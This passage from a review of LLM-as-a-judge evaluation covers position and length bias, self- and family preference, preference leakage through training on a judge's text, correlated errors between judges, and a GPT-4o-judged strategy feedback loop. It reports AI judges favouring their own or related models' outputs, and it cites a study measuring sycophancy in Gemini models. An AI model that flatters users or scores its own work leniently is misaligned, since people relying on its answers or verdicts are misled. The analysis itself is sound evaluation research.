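Reasoning helped most on code and least on factual questions. That makes sense if the harmful choices come from unnoticed mistakes, because a judge can trace a program line by line, but longer reasoning won't supply a fact it never learned. The R1-trained judges averaged 1,200 to 1,520 tokens before each verdict on code, compared with about 400 to 510 on factual questions.

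The comparison between the first two columns is cleaner because the same model judges the same answers in both. The R1-trained versions are different models that judged their own answers, so they were wrong on different problems. The harmful rate also falls when a judge calls a tie instead of choosing its own wrong answer, so a lower rate doesn't always mean the judge found the right answer.

### Larger and newer judges

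The evidence on position and length bias is more encouraging. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared upgrading a judge to a larger model with upgrading it to a newer release. They had Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters and four successive releases by the developer MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7, judge the same answers from four datasets.

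On LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict in 32.0% of cases when the two answers swapped places. The MiniMax models did so in 11.7% to 14.7% of cases, with the newest release, M2.7, at the top of that range. Length bias, measured by padding answers with a fixed, harmless piece of text, was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

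Across the eight judges, accuracy on LLMBar had a correlation of −0.96 with how often a judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. Part of this follows from the definitions, since a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders. The correlation also covers only eight models from two developers on one dataset, and the study didn't measure self-preference.

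A bigger judge was not reliably more accurate. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 67.8% on LLMBar and from 62.5% to 68.8% on human preferences from Chatbot Arena. On PandaLM, another set of pairs, it fell from 77.9% to 76.9%, well within the margin of error. The team ran 18 tests, each of a single upgrade step. After they corrected for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters remained significant, on LLMBar and Arena. None of the MiniMax upgrades produced a reliable gain.

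Taking a majority vote from repeated runs of the same judge helped little. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% on LLMBar with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, because it mostly repeated the same errors. Panels of different models also improved less than they would have if their errors were independent. Debates between a weak and a strong judge produced much larger improvements, up to 32 percentage points. However, the team's software counted any unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened, so Yang and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to the debate itself.

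A judge's release date also does not predict how its scores will change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on 14,882 verdicts, found that replacing a judge can shift the general level of the scores, change how the judge applies particular criteria, and alter how finely it distinguishes between answers. These changes can occur separately, and a newer judge may be harsher or more lenient. If the new judge ranks the answers differently, adding a constant to its scores will not restore the old results.

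Cheaper judges can also have an advantage. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, describe small models trained to judge as more robust to common biases than large general models that are only prompted to judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested judges on finding the best answers in a set. A frontier judge found all of them for about $0.42, but a cheap judge corrected for position bias was better value if missing a few was acceptable.

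### GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5

Abdoli, Cilibrasi and Al-Shikh (2025), in *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns*, go further and claim that competence at evaluation does not scale with general capability. They had GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 judge 762 image descriptions by NVIDIA's Describe Anything Model, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. They report that GPT-4o-mini was the most consistent judge and GPT-4o was particularly good at detecting errors, while GPT-5 was extremely conservative and its scores varied a lot.

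Each judge worked from a human-written description of the image. It wrote questions about what a good description should and should not contain, then checked the model's description against them. It also rated the description from 0 to 1 for accuracy (A), completeness (C) and unsupported details (P). The team combined these ratings as follows:

holistic score = 0.6 × A + 0.4 × C − P

The questions counted for 60% of the final score and the holistic score for 40%. The differences between the judges persisted in a control experiment where Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, so they don't arise only because one GPT model writes harder questions than another.

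This design can show that three judges behave differently, but it can't rank their competence because people don't check the verdicts at any stage. Consistency doesn't establish competence, since a judge that gave every description 0.7 would be perfectly consistent and useless, while widely varying scores may be correct if the descriptions vary widely in quality. GPT-5's conservatism may likewise just be severity. With only one executor, the experiment also can't show whether a judge favours one model over another.

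Judges can also legitimately disagree about how to apply the scoring rule. A detail counts as unsupported if the human description doesn't mention it, even if it is clearly visible in the picture. If two judges both give a description 0.8 for accuracy and 0.6 for completeness, but one deducts 0.1 for unsupported details and the other 0.4, the scores are 0.62 and 0.32. Without a reference score, nobody can tell whether the second judge is reading the instructions more literally or is worse at judging. The experiment by Abdoli and colleagues doesn't test their claim, though the claim could be true.

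### Errors that the judge cannot detect

Without a reference solution, a judge that can't solve the problem or check the steps can rely only on surface features, such as fluent wording, a confident tone and tidy formatting. Modern models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so such a judge passes many wrong answers.

A judge that misses errors can hide real differences between executors even if it treats them all alike. Suppose executor A answers 70% of the questions correctly and executor B 60%. The judge accepts every right answer but catches only half of the wrong ones. It will give A 70 + 15 = 85% and B 60 + 20 = 80%. The true gap of 10 points shrinks to 5 because the judge overlooks more mistakes by the executor that makes more of them. A judge that caught 90% of the errors would show a gap of 9 points.

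This kind of leniency is common when judges score answers one at a time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts and found that their scores clustered near the top of the scale, because most answers look good in isolation.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a trial of a policy assistant for students, shows how much it matters what the judge can check. GPT-5.4 scored answers by the far smaller Llama 3.2 3B from 0 to 2 on both groundedness and correctness. Groundedness meant whether the policy text that the assistant had retrieved supported the answer, and the judge was also given that text.

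| Criterion | Human average | GPT-5.4 average | Agreement beyond chance (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 1.632 | 1.667 | 0.400 |
| Correctness | 1.240 | 1.442 | 0.144 |

The judge's average score for groundedness was close to the human average, but its average for correctness was 0.2 points higher, and its correctness scores agreed with people's only slightly more than chance would predict. The retrieved text may sometimes have lacked the information needed to spot a mistake, or the judge and the human raters may have had different standards for partial credit. GPT-5.4 was not a reliable judge of correctness, even though it was much stronger than the executor.

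Strong judges do much better with explicit criteria. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol marked 384 criteria as met or not met for each of three systems. It agreed with the majority of three annotators on whether a response passed overall in 88.9% of cases, while the annotators agreed with one another in 86.3%. It was slightly harsher than the annotators but ranked the three systems in the same order.

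In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of little-known facts, the same judge came close to human scores but overstated the share of complete answers for all four executors, by 0.9 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.4 for Kimi K3, 1.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for itself (GPT-5.6 Sol). The order of the four models did not change. The extra credit for its own answers is small, and annotator errors could account for some of it, but a half-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and a rival would not be safe to report.

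Passing the usual bias tests doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice errors. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) cites an audit of 21 judges and about 541,000 verdicts that found negligible length bias in every judge. But such audits change something irrelevant, such as length, and check that the verdict stays the same. They don't test whether the verdict changes when the substance does. A judge might ignore padding and still miss the difference between claiming that a method may improve performance in one river basin and claiming that it does so in all of them.

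Someone who knows the correct answer has to supply the missing check. The data released with *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the limits of model judges without human grounding, include GPT-4o and Gemma-2-2B answers to finance questions, with each answer labelled for correctness. Labels like these let an evaluator look separately at the questions a judge gets wrong itself. Most of the judge's failures may be on those questions, hidden by a good overall agreement rate.

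### How many human labels can a judge save?

The opposite error, rejecting right answers, becomes serious when the executor is better than the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80 of which are right. Executor A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and executor B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. On the rest, both give the same wrong answers as the judge. The judge marks A wrong only on the 5 questions that A got right and the judge got wrong, so A scores 95%. B, the better model, has 10 such questions and scores 90%.

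Real models don't overlap this neatly. But using Llama-3-70B's MMLU answers, 79% of which were right, as the answer key for ten leading models still put their ranking badly out of order.

The usual remedy is to have people check a random sample of the answers and correct the judge's average by the error found there:

corrected score = judge's average on unchecked answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on checked answers

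This estimate, known as prediction-powered inference, is right on average however biased the judge is. The number of human labels that the judge's verdicts can replace depends on ρ, the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. Even with unlimited verdicts, the evaluator needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as would give the same precision without a judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better with randomly chosen labels and right-or-wrong verdicts.

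Their main theorem is that if a judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the executor's answers are, then ρ² is at most 0.5. Using such a judge can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

For example, suppose an executor answers 80% of questions correctly. Without a judge, 1,000 human-checked answers would measure this accuracy to within about 2.5 percentage points. Dorner and colleagues' formulas give the number of human labels needed for the same precision with three different judges, assuming each supplies unlimited verdicts.

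| Judge | Correct verdicts | ρ² | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudges 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones | 80% | 0.26 | 735 |
| Rejects 25% of right answers, accepts no wrong ones | 80% | 0.38 | 625 |
| Misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones | 95% | 0.73 | 268 |

Without correction, the first judge's verdicts would give a score of 68% instead of 80%. They are correct as often as the executor's answers, but save only about a quarter of the human work. The third judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the executor and saves nearly three quarters of that work. A version of the theorem covers this case too. If a judge makes a fraction ε of the executor's mistakes, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε, which is 8 here.

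Savings on real data were modest, staying below a factor of two on MMLU and the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Savings grew when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, but they still stayed below a factor of two when the judged model was near the judge's own level. These experiments used models from 2024, but the theorem depends only on how the models' error rates compare, not on their generation.

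The limit assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Where checking is much easier, as it may be for a program that comes with good tests, a judge can be more reliable than the executor and save more labelling. The limit also concerns measuring one model's score. A developer who only wants to know whether a new version is worse than the old one can skip the answers on which the two score the same, because those can't change the difference. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a method like this, in which a judge helps choose which answers people should check. A bad judge wastes some of the labelling budget but can't invalidate the result.

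*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect measurements instead of using human labels. The method requires the measurements' errors to be independent of one another, given the true answer and the observed features of the task. Even strong judges would fail this condition if they all accepted the same fluent but incorrect answers.

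## Does a judge from another model family remove the bias or hide it?

A judge from another model family removes self-preference, because it wrote none of the answers it scores. It can still favour an executor with a familiar writing style, and it may miss an executor's mistakes because it makes the same ones. These biases are harder to notice when the judge looks independent.

### How large is family preference?

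Awuni and colleagues measured family preference with a crossed design, in which every judge compared every pair of executors. It covered the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, with 194 prompts and 9,312 verdicts. An executor scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if the two orders produced different winners, so each judge's scores average 0.5.

The naive measure compares a judge's score for its own family with its scores for other families, which mixes bias with answer quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other families' answers 0.460 on average, but the other three judges gave Qwen's answers 0.544. About half of the Qwen judge's apparent bias comes from the strength of Qwen's answers. Awuni and colleagues remove this part by comparing different judges' scores for the same executor.

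| Executor family | Score from related judge | Average from other judges | Family preference | Naive measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.06 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.00 |

The Yi judge's family preference is as large as Qwen's, but the judge looks neutral on the naive measure because Yi's answers were the weakest and the preference raised them only to average.

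Awuni and colleagues then added several measures of quality to a regression, including labels from two human annotators, and the family effect did not shrink. This adds little evidence against quality as the explanation, because the crossed design already guards against confusing quality with bias. One related judge and three unrelated ones score every answer, so good answers get related judges no more often than bad answers do, and adding quality to the regression could hardly have changed the result.

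The design also can't show which judge is right. If Gemma's answers deserve 0.543, the Gemma judge is accurate and the other three underrate them.

The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size depends on the analysis. The average family preference was 0.067, and it ranged from 0.039 to 0.231 across 72 alternative analyses. Removing the Qwen judge lowered the average to 0.037. A partial repeat of the experiment with smaller judges from the same families, run at full numerical precision, gave 0.066. However, Awuni and colleagues do not state whether the large or the small model of each family wrote the answers. If the small models did, the repeat also measured self-preference.

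Position bias also hides some of the family preference. A judge that always picks the first answer gives both executors 0.5 across the two orders, whatever its family preference. On the pairs where the judges chose the same winner in both orders, family preference was 0.211. That figure is not a corrected estimate, because some judges contributed far more of these pairs than others.

### Familiar writing

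One proposed explanation is that judges favour text they find easy to predict. The usual measure is perplexity, which depends on the probability that a model gives to each successive token of a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to that model.

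Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that self-preference is caused by familiarity. They found that language models rated low-perplexity text more highly than human evaluators did, whether or not the judge had written it. If they are right, self-preference is a special case of a preference for familiar text, and a judge from another model family will still favour whichever executor writes text it finds predictable.

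Awuni and colleagues tested this idea across families. For the average judge, text from its own family had a perplexity of about 2, and text from other families about 4. When they added the judge's likelihood for each answer to their regression, the coefficient for shared family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, these coefficients correspond to chances of roughly 57% and 53% that the judge prefers the one from its own family.

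The 61% reduction does not establish that familiarity causes that share of family preference. Shared training could make a text more predictable to a judge and also lead the judge to prefer it for some other reason, and clarity may make writing easier to predict. Awuni and colleagues call the reduction descriptive for such reasons. They also measured likelihood only on the first 400 characters of each answer. A proper test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed.

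### Similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are by the answers they choose. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the team's measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

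The observed agreement is the probability that both models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if each spread its wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each give the right option a probability of 0.7 on questions with four options. If they were independent, they would both be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and pick the same wrong option with probability 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.03, so the expected agreement is 0.52. If they actually agree 76% of the time, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

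Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. The judges had no answer key. The models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, and the team used those answers to calculate CAPA and each model's real accuracy.

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% versus 51%). Across all the judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models deserve high scores and also resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were lower but still significant for every judge, from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65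 for several smaller models.

This result could arise without the judge preferring anything about the executor, since the judge may accept mistakes it would have made. The effect is still pair-specific bias, because an equally accurate executor that makes different mistakes gets a lower score. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style would not remove it. Goel and colleagues note that they have shown only a correlation, because nobody has a good way to make one model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

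### Text inherited from other models

A judge may also favour a model trained on the judge's own text, which Li and colleagues call preference leakage. They report a relative leakage score of 23.6% for two copies of Mistral-7B, one trained on text from GPT-4o and the other on text from Gemini-1.5-flash. If the copies were equally good and the two judges equally biased, each copy would win about 62% of contests when judged by its own teacher and 38% when judged by the other.

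They then varied how closely the judges were related to the models that wrote the training text.

| Relation of each judge to the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote it | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's text wrote it | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same family and series wrote it | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series wrote it | 2.8% |

The bias hardly weakened when the text passed through an intermediate model. A developer who trains a model on an open model's answers may therefore give it a judge's preferences without using that judge's text directly. Li and colleagues also mixed the teachers' text with other training data and found that leakage grew with the teachers' share, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

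Leakage also depended on the form of training. It fell to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of the copy's answers, and to −2.7% when the model only saw four of a teacher's answers in its prompt.

The judges favoured their students even though, when asked directly, all three were close to or below chance at picking out text by the copies they had taught. A small classifier trained to identify which of three copies had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had left detectable traces. Leakage between the GPT and Gemini copies fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic traces, and to 9.8% when the formatting was removed. Chen and colleagues, who devised the DBG score, also found that a judge's later training data affects how much it favours itself.

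The near-zero leakage between GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 has two possible explanations, and the leakage scores fit both. Perhaps neither teacher favours its own students, and Gemini's bias alone produced the high scores in both pairings that included it. Or perhaps GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 prefer similar outputs, so each favours the other's students about as much as its own. In the second case, using LLaMA-3.3 to check GPT-4o's verdicts would make a biased result look confirmed.

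### Two judges can be wrong together

People often ask for a second judge from another developer because they expect its errors to be independent of the first judge's. Suppose two judges each give the wrong verdict on 200 of 1,000 answers, and every verdict is either "right" or "wrong". The table compares independent errors with a case in which the judges share 100 of their 200 errors.

| | Independent errors | 100 shared errors |
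|---|---|---|
| Both judges correct | 640 | 700 |
| Both judges wrong | 40 | 100 |
| Judges disagree | 320 | 200 |
| Agreement | 68% | 80% |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | 5.9% | 12.5% |

Each judge is as accurate as before. Their agreement has risen from 68% to 80%, but an agreed verdict is now twice as likely to be wrong. Someone who saw only the agreement rate would trust the worse pair more.

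Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the three wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

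Random choice underestimates how often independent models would agree, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 70% of each model's wrong answers fall on one option, 20% on another and 10% on the third, two independent models will agree on 54% of their joint errors. So high agreement doesn't prove that the models share training data or ancestry. The cause matters little to someone relying on a second judge, because an error that both judges make goes undetected.

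On Helm, accuracy affected shared errors more than the developer did. The regression by Kim and colleagues implies that two average models from one company choose the same wrong option about 62% of the time, compared with about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company and a base architecture had a greater effect than accuracy. Changing the developer can therefore reduce shared errors, but choosing two strong judges can increase them again.

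The developer's name can also be a misleading guide to whether two models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes were.

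A later test looked at errors in judging. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports the errors of nine judges on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, close to the 0.375 in the example above. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

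effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

### Are OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models related?

These findings matter for experiments in which GPT-4o judges DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's models were trained on text from OpenAI's models, preference leakage would lead GPT-4o to favour DeepSeek over an equally good executor that was not trained on such text.

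If a classifier found that DeepSeek writes like GPT-4o, or CAPA showed that the two make similar mistakes, the cause could be deliberate distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. The resemblance would not prove distillation, though, because it could also come from training on the same web pages, some of which contain chatbot text, or from tuning both models to please similar human raters.

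A developer that accuses a rival of distillation has a commercial interest in doing so, and so does a rival that denies it. Training records and logs of who queried which model would be much stronger evidence than their statements, but outsiders rarely see them.

An evaluator can measure the resemblance between two models without knowing its cause. The close agreement between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on the crisis reports in *OPOR-Bench* weakly suggests that they have similar preferences, but two competent judges with little bias would also agree. Liu's premise that GPT-4o is unrelated to DeepSeek remains an assumption.

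### Checking Gemini with DeepSeek

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty, in 8,830 responses by eight Gemini models. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, one of the eight, scored each response from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5. As an outside check, Keough had DeepSeek V3 score a subset, with 582 valid comparisons, because DeepSeek V3's developer is outside the Western AI industry.

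The two judges agreed on 93.3% of the pass-or-fail verdicts, only slightly more than expected by chance. Gemini passed 95.6% of all responses, and two judges that each passed this share at random would agree about 92% of the time. The numerical scores are more informative, and their correlation averaged 0.55.

Gemini's sycophancy scores were 0.34 points higher than DeepSeek's on average. Keough takes this as evidence that Gemini is the stricter judge and that the reported sycophancy is, if anything, too high. But every executor was a Gemini model, so the difference combines severity with family preference. Gemini might be 0.60 points stricter than DeepSeek on all models and 0.26 points more lenient towards its own family, which would also produce the 0.34 difference. Separating the two would require both judges to score some models from other families.

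The check found no sign that Gemini favours its own generation over older Gemini models. In the batch that covered all three generations, the gaps between the judges were 0.56, 0.50 and 0.51 points. An earlier analysis had seemed to show favouritism because the gap fell to 0.19 points for the newest generation, but Keough later traced the fall to 200 responses from a separate batch. The gap was 0.48 for the judge's own responses and 0.54 for a closely related model, a difference too small to interpret with only about 54 comparisons for each.

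Keough also compared the original judge with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and GLM-5.2 on 1,200 responses. The highest and lowest of the four scores differed by an average of 0.14 points on responses the original judge considered clean, but by 1.66 on moderately sycophantic ones. A high overall agreement rate can therefore come mostly from easy cases, while the judges disagree on the cases where an evaluator most needs help.

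### Checking GPT-5-Nano with GLM-5

In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models generate simulated therapy conversations. One of the six, GPT-5-Nano, also scored the conversations on a five-point scale. To check for self-preference, the team also had them scored by GLM-5, which had written none of them.

| Executor | GPT-5-Nano's score | GLM-5's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
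| GPT-5-Nano | 4.45 | 4.69 | −0.24 |
| Phi-4-14B | 4.31 | 4.78 | −0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 3.94 | 4.17 | −0.23 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 3.93 | 4.49 | −0.57 |
| OpenChat-7B | 3.20 | 2.83 | +0.37 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.82 | 2.59 | +0.23 |

A judge can give its own work lower scores than another judge does and still move itself into first place by marking its closest rival down more. GPT-5-Nano scored its own conversations 0.24 points lower than GLM-5 did, and Meng and colleagues conclude that it does not inflate its own scores. But it scored Phi's conversations 0.47 points lower than GLM-5 did. As a result, GPT-5-Nano put itself 0.14 points ahead of Phi, while GLM-5 put Phi 0.09 points ahead.

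The judges also used the scale differently. GLM-5's averages ran from 2.59 to 4.78, while GPT-5-Nano's covered a narrower range, so subtracting one judge's scores from the other's makes GPT-5-Nano look harsh on good executors and lenient on weak ones. A straight line fitted to both judges' scores for the other five executors predicts that GPT-5-Nano would give its own conversations about 4.19. It gave them 4.45, which is 0.26 higher, so after this adjustment it appears to overrate its own conversations rather than underrate them. However, five executors are too few to rule out chance, and the calculation treats GLM-5's scores as the standard.

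Both judges ranked the same four executors above OpenChat and Gemma, so the broad ranking doesn't depend on GPT-5-Nano alone. The check can't show which of the top two is better, because GLM-5 may be biased towards Phi.

Experts' ratings are a better test, and they show that both judges rated naturalness too high. GPT-5-Nano gave its own conversations an average of 4.39, and GLM-5 gave them 4.81. Two annotators with a background in clinical psychology rated 20 of the conversations and gave them an average of 3.20, though some of this gap may be because the experts were stricter. GLM-5's individual scores followed the experts' slightly more closely than GPT-5-Nano's did (a correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.01), but its average was further from theirs.

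## What was reported when GPT-4o judged DeepSeek in a feedback loop?

In all these comparisons, the judge scored the executor's finished answers. In a feedback loop, each verdict also changes how the executor answers the next task, so a slight preference for one style can grow from round to round. Liu built such a loop for *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse*, with GPT-4o as the judge and DeepSeek-chat as the executor, and ran it in May and June 2026.

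The executor's parameters never change. A small program around it keeps a list of 11 strategies, which are short instructions placed before the task. Each strategy has a weight, which is the probability of choosing it and starts at 1/11, or 9.1%. Liu calls the procedure test-time reinforcement learning because the system learns from rewards while it is in use, not during training.

### One round of the loop

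Each round begins with a task and a strategy, which the program draws at random according to the weights. DeepSeek-chat answers the task twice, once with the drawn strategy and once with a fixed baseline instruction to work step by step. GPT-4o picks the better answer. The program multiplies the drawn strategy's weight by 1.08 if it wins and by 0.96 if it loses. No weight may fall below 0.001. The program then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

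If the first draw is "synthesis", the instruction to combine several perspectives, a win raises its weight from 9.09% to 9.75% and lowers each of the others to 9.03%. A loss lowers the weight of "synthesis" to 8.76%. *EPC* (2026), a later protocol paper for the same experiment, instead describes the update as adding 0.08 or subtracting 0.04, which would change the weights much faster.

Because a win adds twice as much as a loss takes away, a strategy gains weight on average if it wins more than a third of its comparisons. A strategy that gains weight comes up more often, so it gets more chances to gain.

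The baseline, "step by step", is one of the 11 strategies. When the program draws it, GPT-4o compares two answers that DeepSeek-chat wrote under the same instruction, so the drawn one should win about half the time. At that rate, the baseline's weight grows by about 2% per draw before rescaling. The weight of a strategy that wins only one comparison in five shrinks by 1.6% per draw. Liu acknowledges that this favours the baseline, and he offers a simulated judge with random verdicts to measure how much concentration the procedure produces without any real preference.

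DeepSeek-chat writes both of the answers that GPT-4o judges in this experiment, so any general bias GPT-4o has for or against DeepSeek's writing largely cancels out. The weights respond to GPT-4o's preference for one way of answering over another, whether or not those answers are better. This differs from self-preference and family preference, which concern who wrote the text.

The reference prompt in *EPC* gives the judge the task, the name of each strategy and only the first 300 characters of each answer, and instructs it to reply with the single letter A or B. Step-by-step answers in a later sample averaged 1,428 characters, so a judge with this prompt would read about the first fifth of a typical one. Liu reports that the two answers alternated between first and second place, but the printed prompt always puts the drawn strategy first.

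### The tasks

There were eight text tasks and eight "visual" ones. Liu's paper doesn't list them, but *EPC* includes a reference set. Its text tasks cover why the sky is blue, why leaves change colour in autumn, how vaccines and computers work, the water cycle, supply and demand, the difference between weather and climate, and the arguments for and against remote work. Liu mentions arithmetic and coding tasks, which this set lacks, so his first run may have used different tasks.

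The eight visual tasks are all written questions. They cover composing a photograph of a sunset, recognising symmetry in a building, drawing in perspective, telling a circle from a sphere, balance in paintings, the colour wheel, memorable logos, and lighting and mood in photographs. Neither GPT-4o nor DeepSeek-chat received images, and GPT-4o-mini was the only judge Liu tried that did. Liu calls the lack of images a significant limitation, because an instruction to reason from a mental image may mean little for a model that receives no images.

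### Where the weight went

The first run had 16 rounds, alternating between text and visual tasks. The table shows the final weights, with the instructions in shortened form.

| Strategy | Instruction | Type | Final weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| step_by_step | Solve in steps and show each one | Text | 48.4 |
| evidence_cite | Cite facts and evidence | Text | 19.2 |
| first_principles | Derive the answer from first principles | Text | 6.0 |
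| synthesis | Combine several perspectives | Text | 6.0 |
| aesthetic_frame | Evaluate within an aesthetic framework | Visual | 6.0 |
| counterfactual | Consider edge cases and what-ifs | Text | 3.4 |
| critical_check | Answer, then review and revise | Text | 3.3 |
| analogy_meta | Explain with analogies and examples | Text | 2.7 |
| spatial_decompose | Break the problem into geometric parts | Visual | 2.1 |
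| creative_leap | Look for an unconventional solution | Text | 2.0 |
| visual_grounding | Form a mental image and reason from it | Visual | 1.0 |

"Step by step" ended with almost half the weight, which is more than the multiplication rule in Liu's paper can produce in 16 rounds. The three visual strategies together had 9.1%, compared with 27.3% under an equal split. Liu concludes that the judge nearly eliminated them, though one of them, "aesthetic_frame", tied for third place and finished ahead of four text strategies.

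To summarise the weights in one number, Liu uses the Preference Collapse Index (PCI), which he introduced in earlier work on text-only loops:

PCI = standard deviation of the weights ÷ mean of the weights

With 11 strategies, the mean weight is always 1/11, or about 9.1%. If all the weights are equal, the standard deviation and the PCI are both 0. If one strategy has all the weight, the PCI is √10, or about 3.16. The weights in the table have a standard deviation of about 13.3 percentage points, so their PCI is 13.3 ÷ 9.1, or about 1.46.

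Liu compares this result with three others.

| Source of the verdicts | PCI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.464 | One run of 16 rounds |
| Coin-flip judge | 0.716 | Mean of 200 simulated runs of 16 rounds |
| DeepSeek-chat judging itself | 0.461 | Text-only self-evaluation |
| Correctness check | 0.251 | Checkable text tasks, with coin flips for visual tasks |

The PCI with GPT-4o as judge was 3.2 times the PCI when DeepSeek-chat judged its own answers, and twice the PCI with a coin-flip judge. Self-evaluation therefore scored below the coin flip, and Liu suggests that a model judging its own answers may help preserve variety, though a later measurement of the same self-evaluation gave 0.741. The paper's most prominent numbers, 48.4% and 1.464, both come from a single run that cost about $0.12 and took about five minutes.

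Even a perfect judge would produce a high PCI if working step by step really gave the best answers. Liu included the correctness check to account for this. On text tasks with a verifiable answer, a program replaced the judge and gave the drawn strategy the win only if it got the right answer and the baseline did not. If both were right or both wrong, the weights stayed the same. Liu attributes the difference between the PCIs of 0.251 and 1.464 to the judge. But a capable executor will often get easy questions right under either instruction, and these ties keep the PCI low. The check also doesn't measure clarity or usefulness, which are legitimate reasons to prefer one correct explanation over another.

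Liu also reports a PCI of 1.348 for text tasks and 1.464 for visual tasks. The weights hardly differed between the two. Half the sum of the absolute differences was 0.043, which means that moving 4.3% of the weight would turn one set into the other. GPT-4o seems to have favoured the same instruction for both types of task.

### Carrying a preference from one type of task to the other

The second experiment tests whether weights that the agent learned on one type of task affect what it does on the other. It has four training phases of 30 rounds each:

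1. Start with equal weights and train on text tasks only. The result is w(T).
2. Start with equal weights and train on visual tasks only. The result is w(V).
3. Start from w(T) and train on visual tasks. The result is w(T→V).
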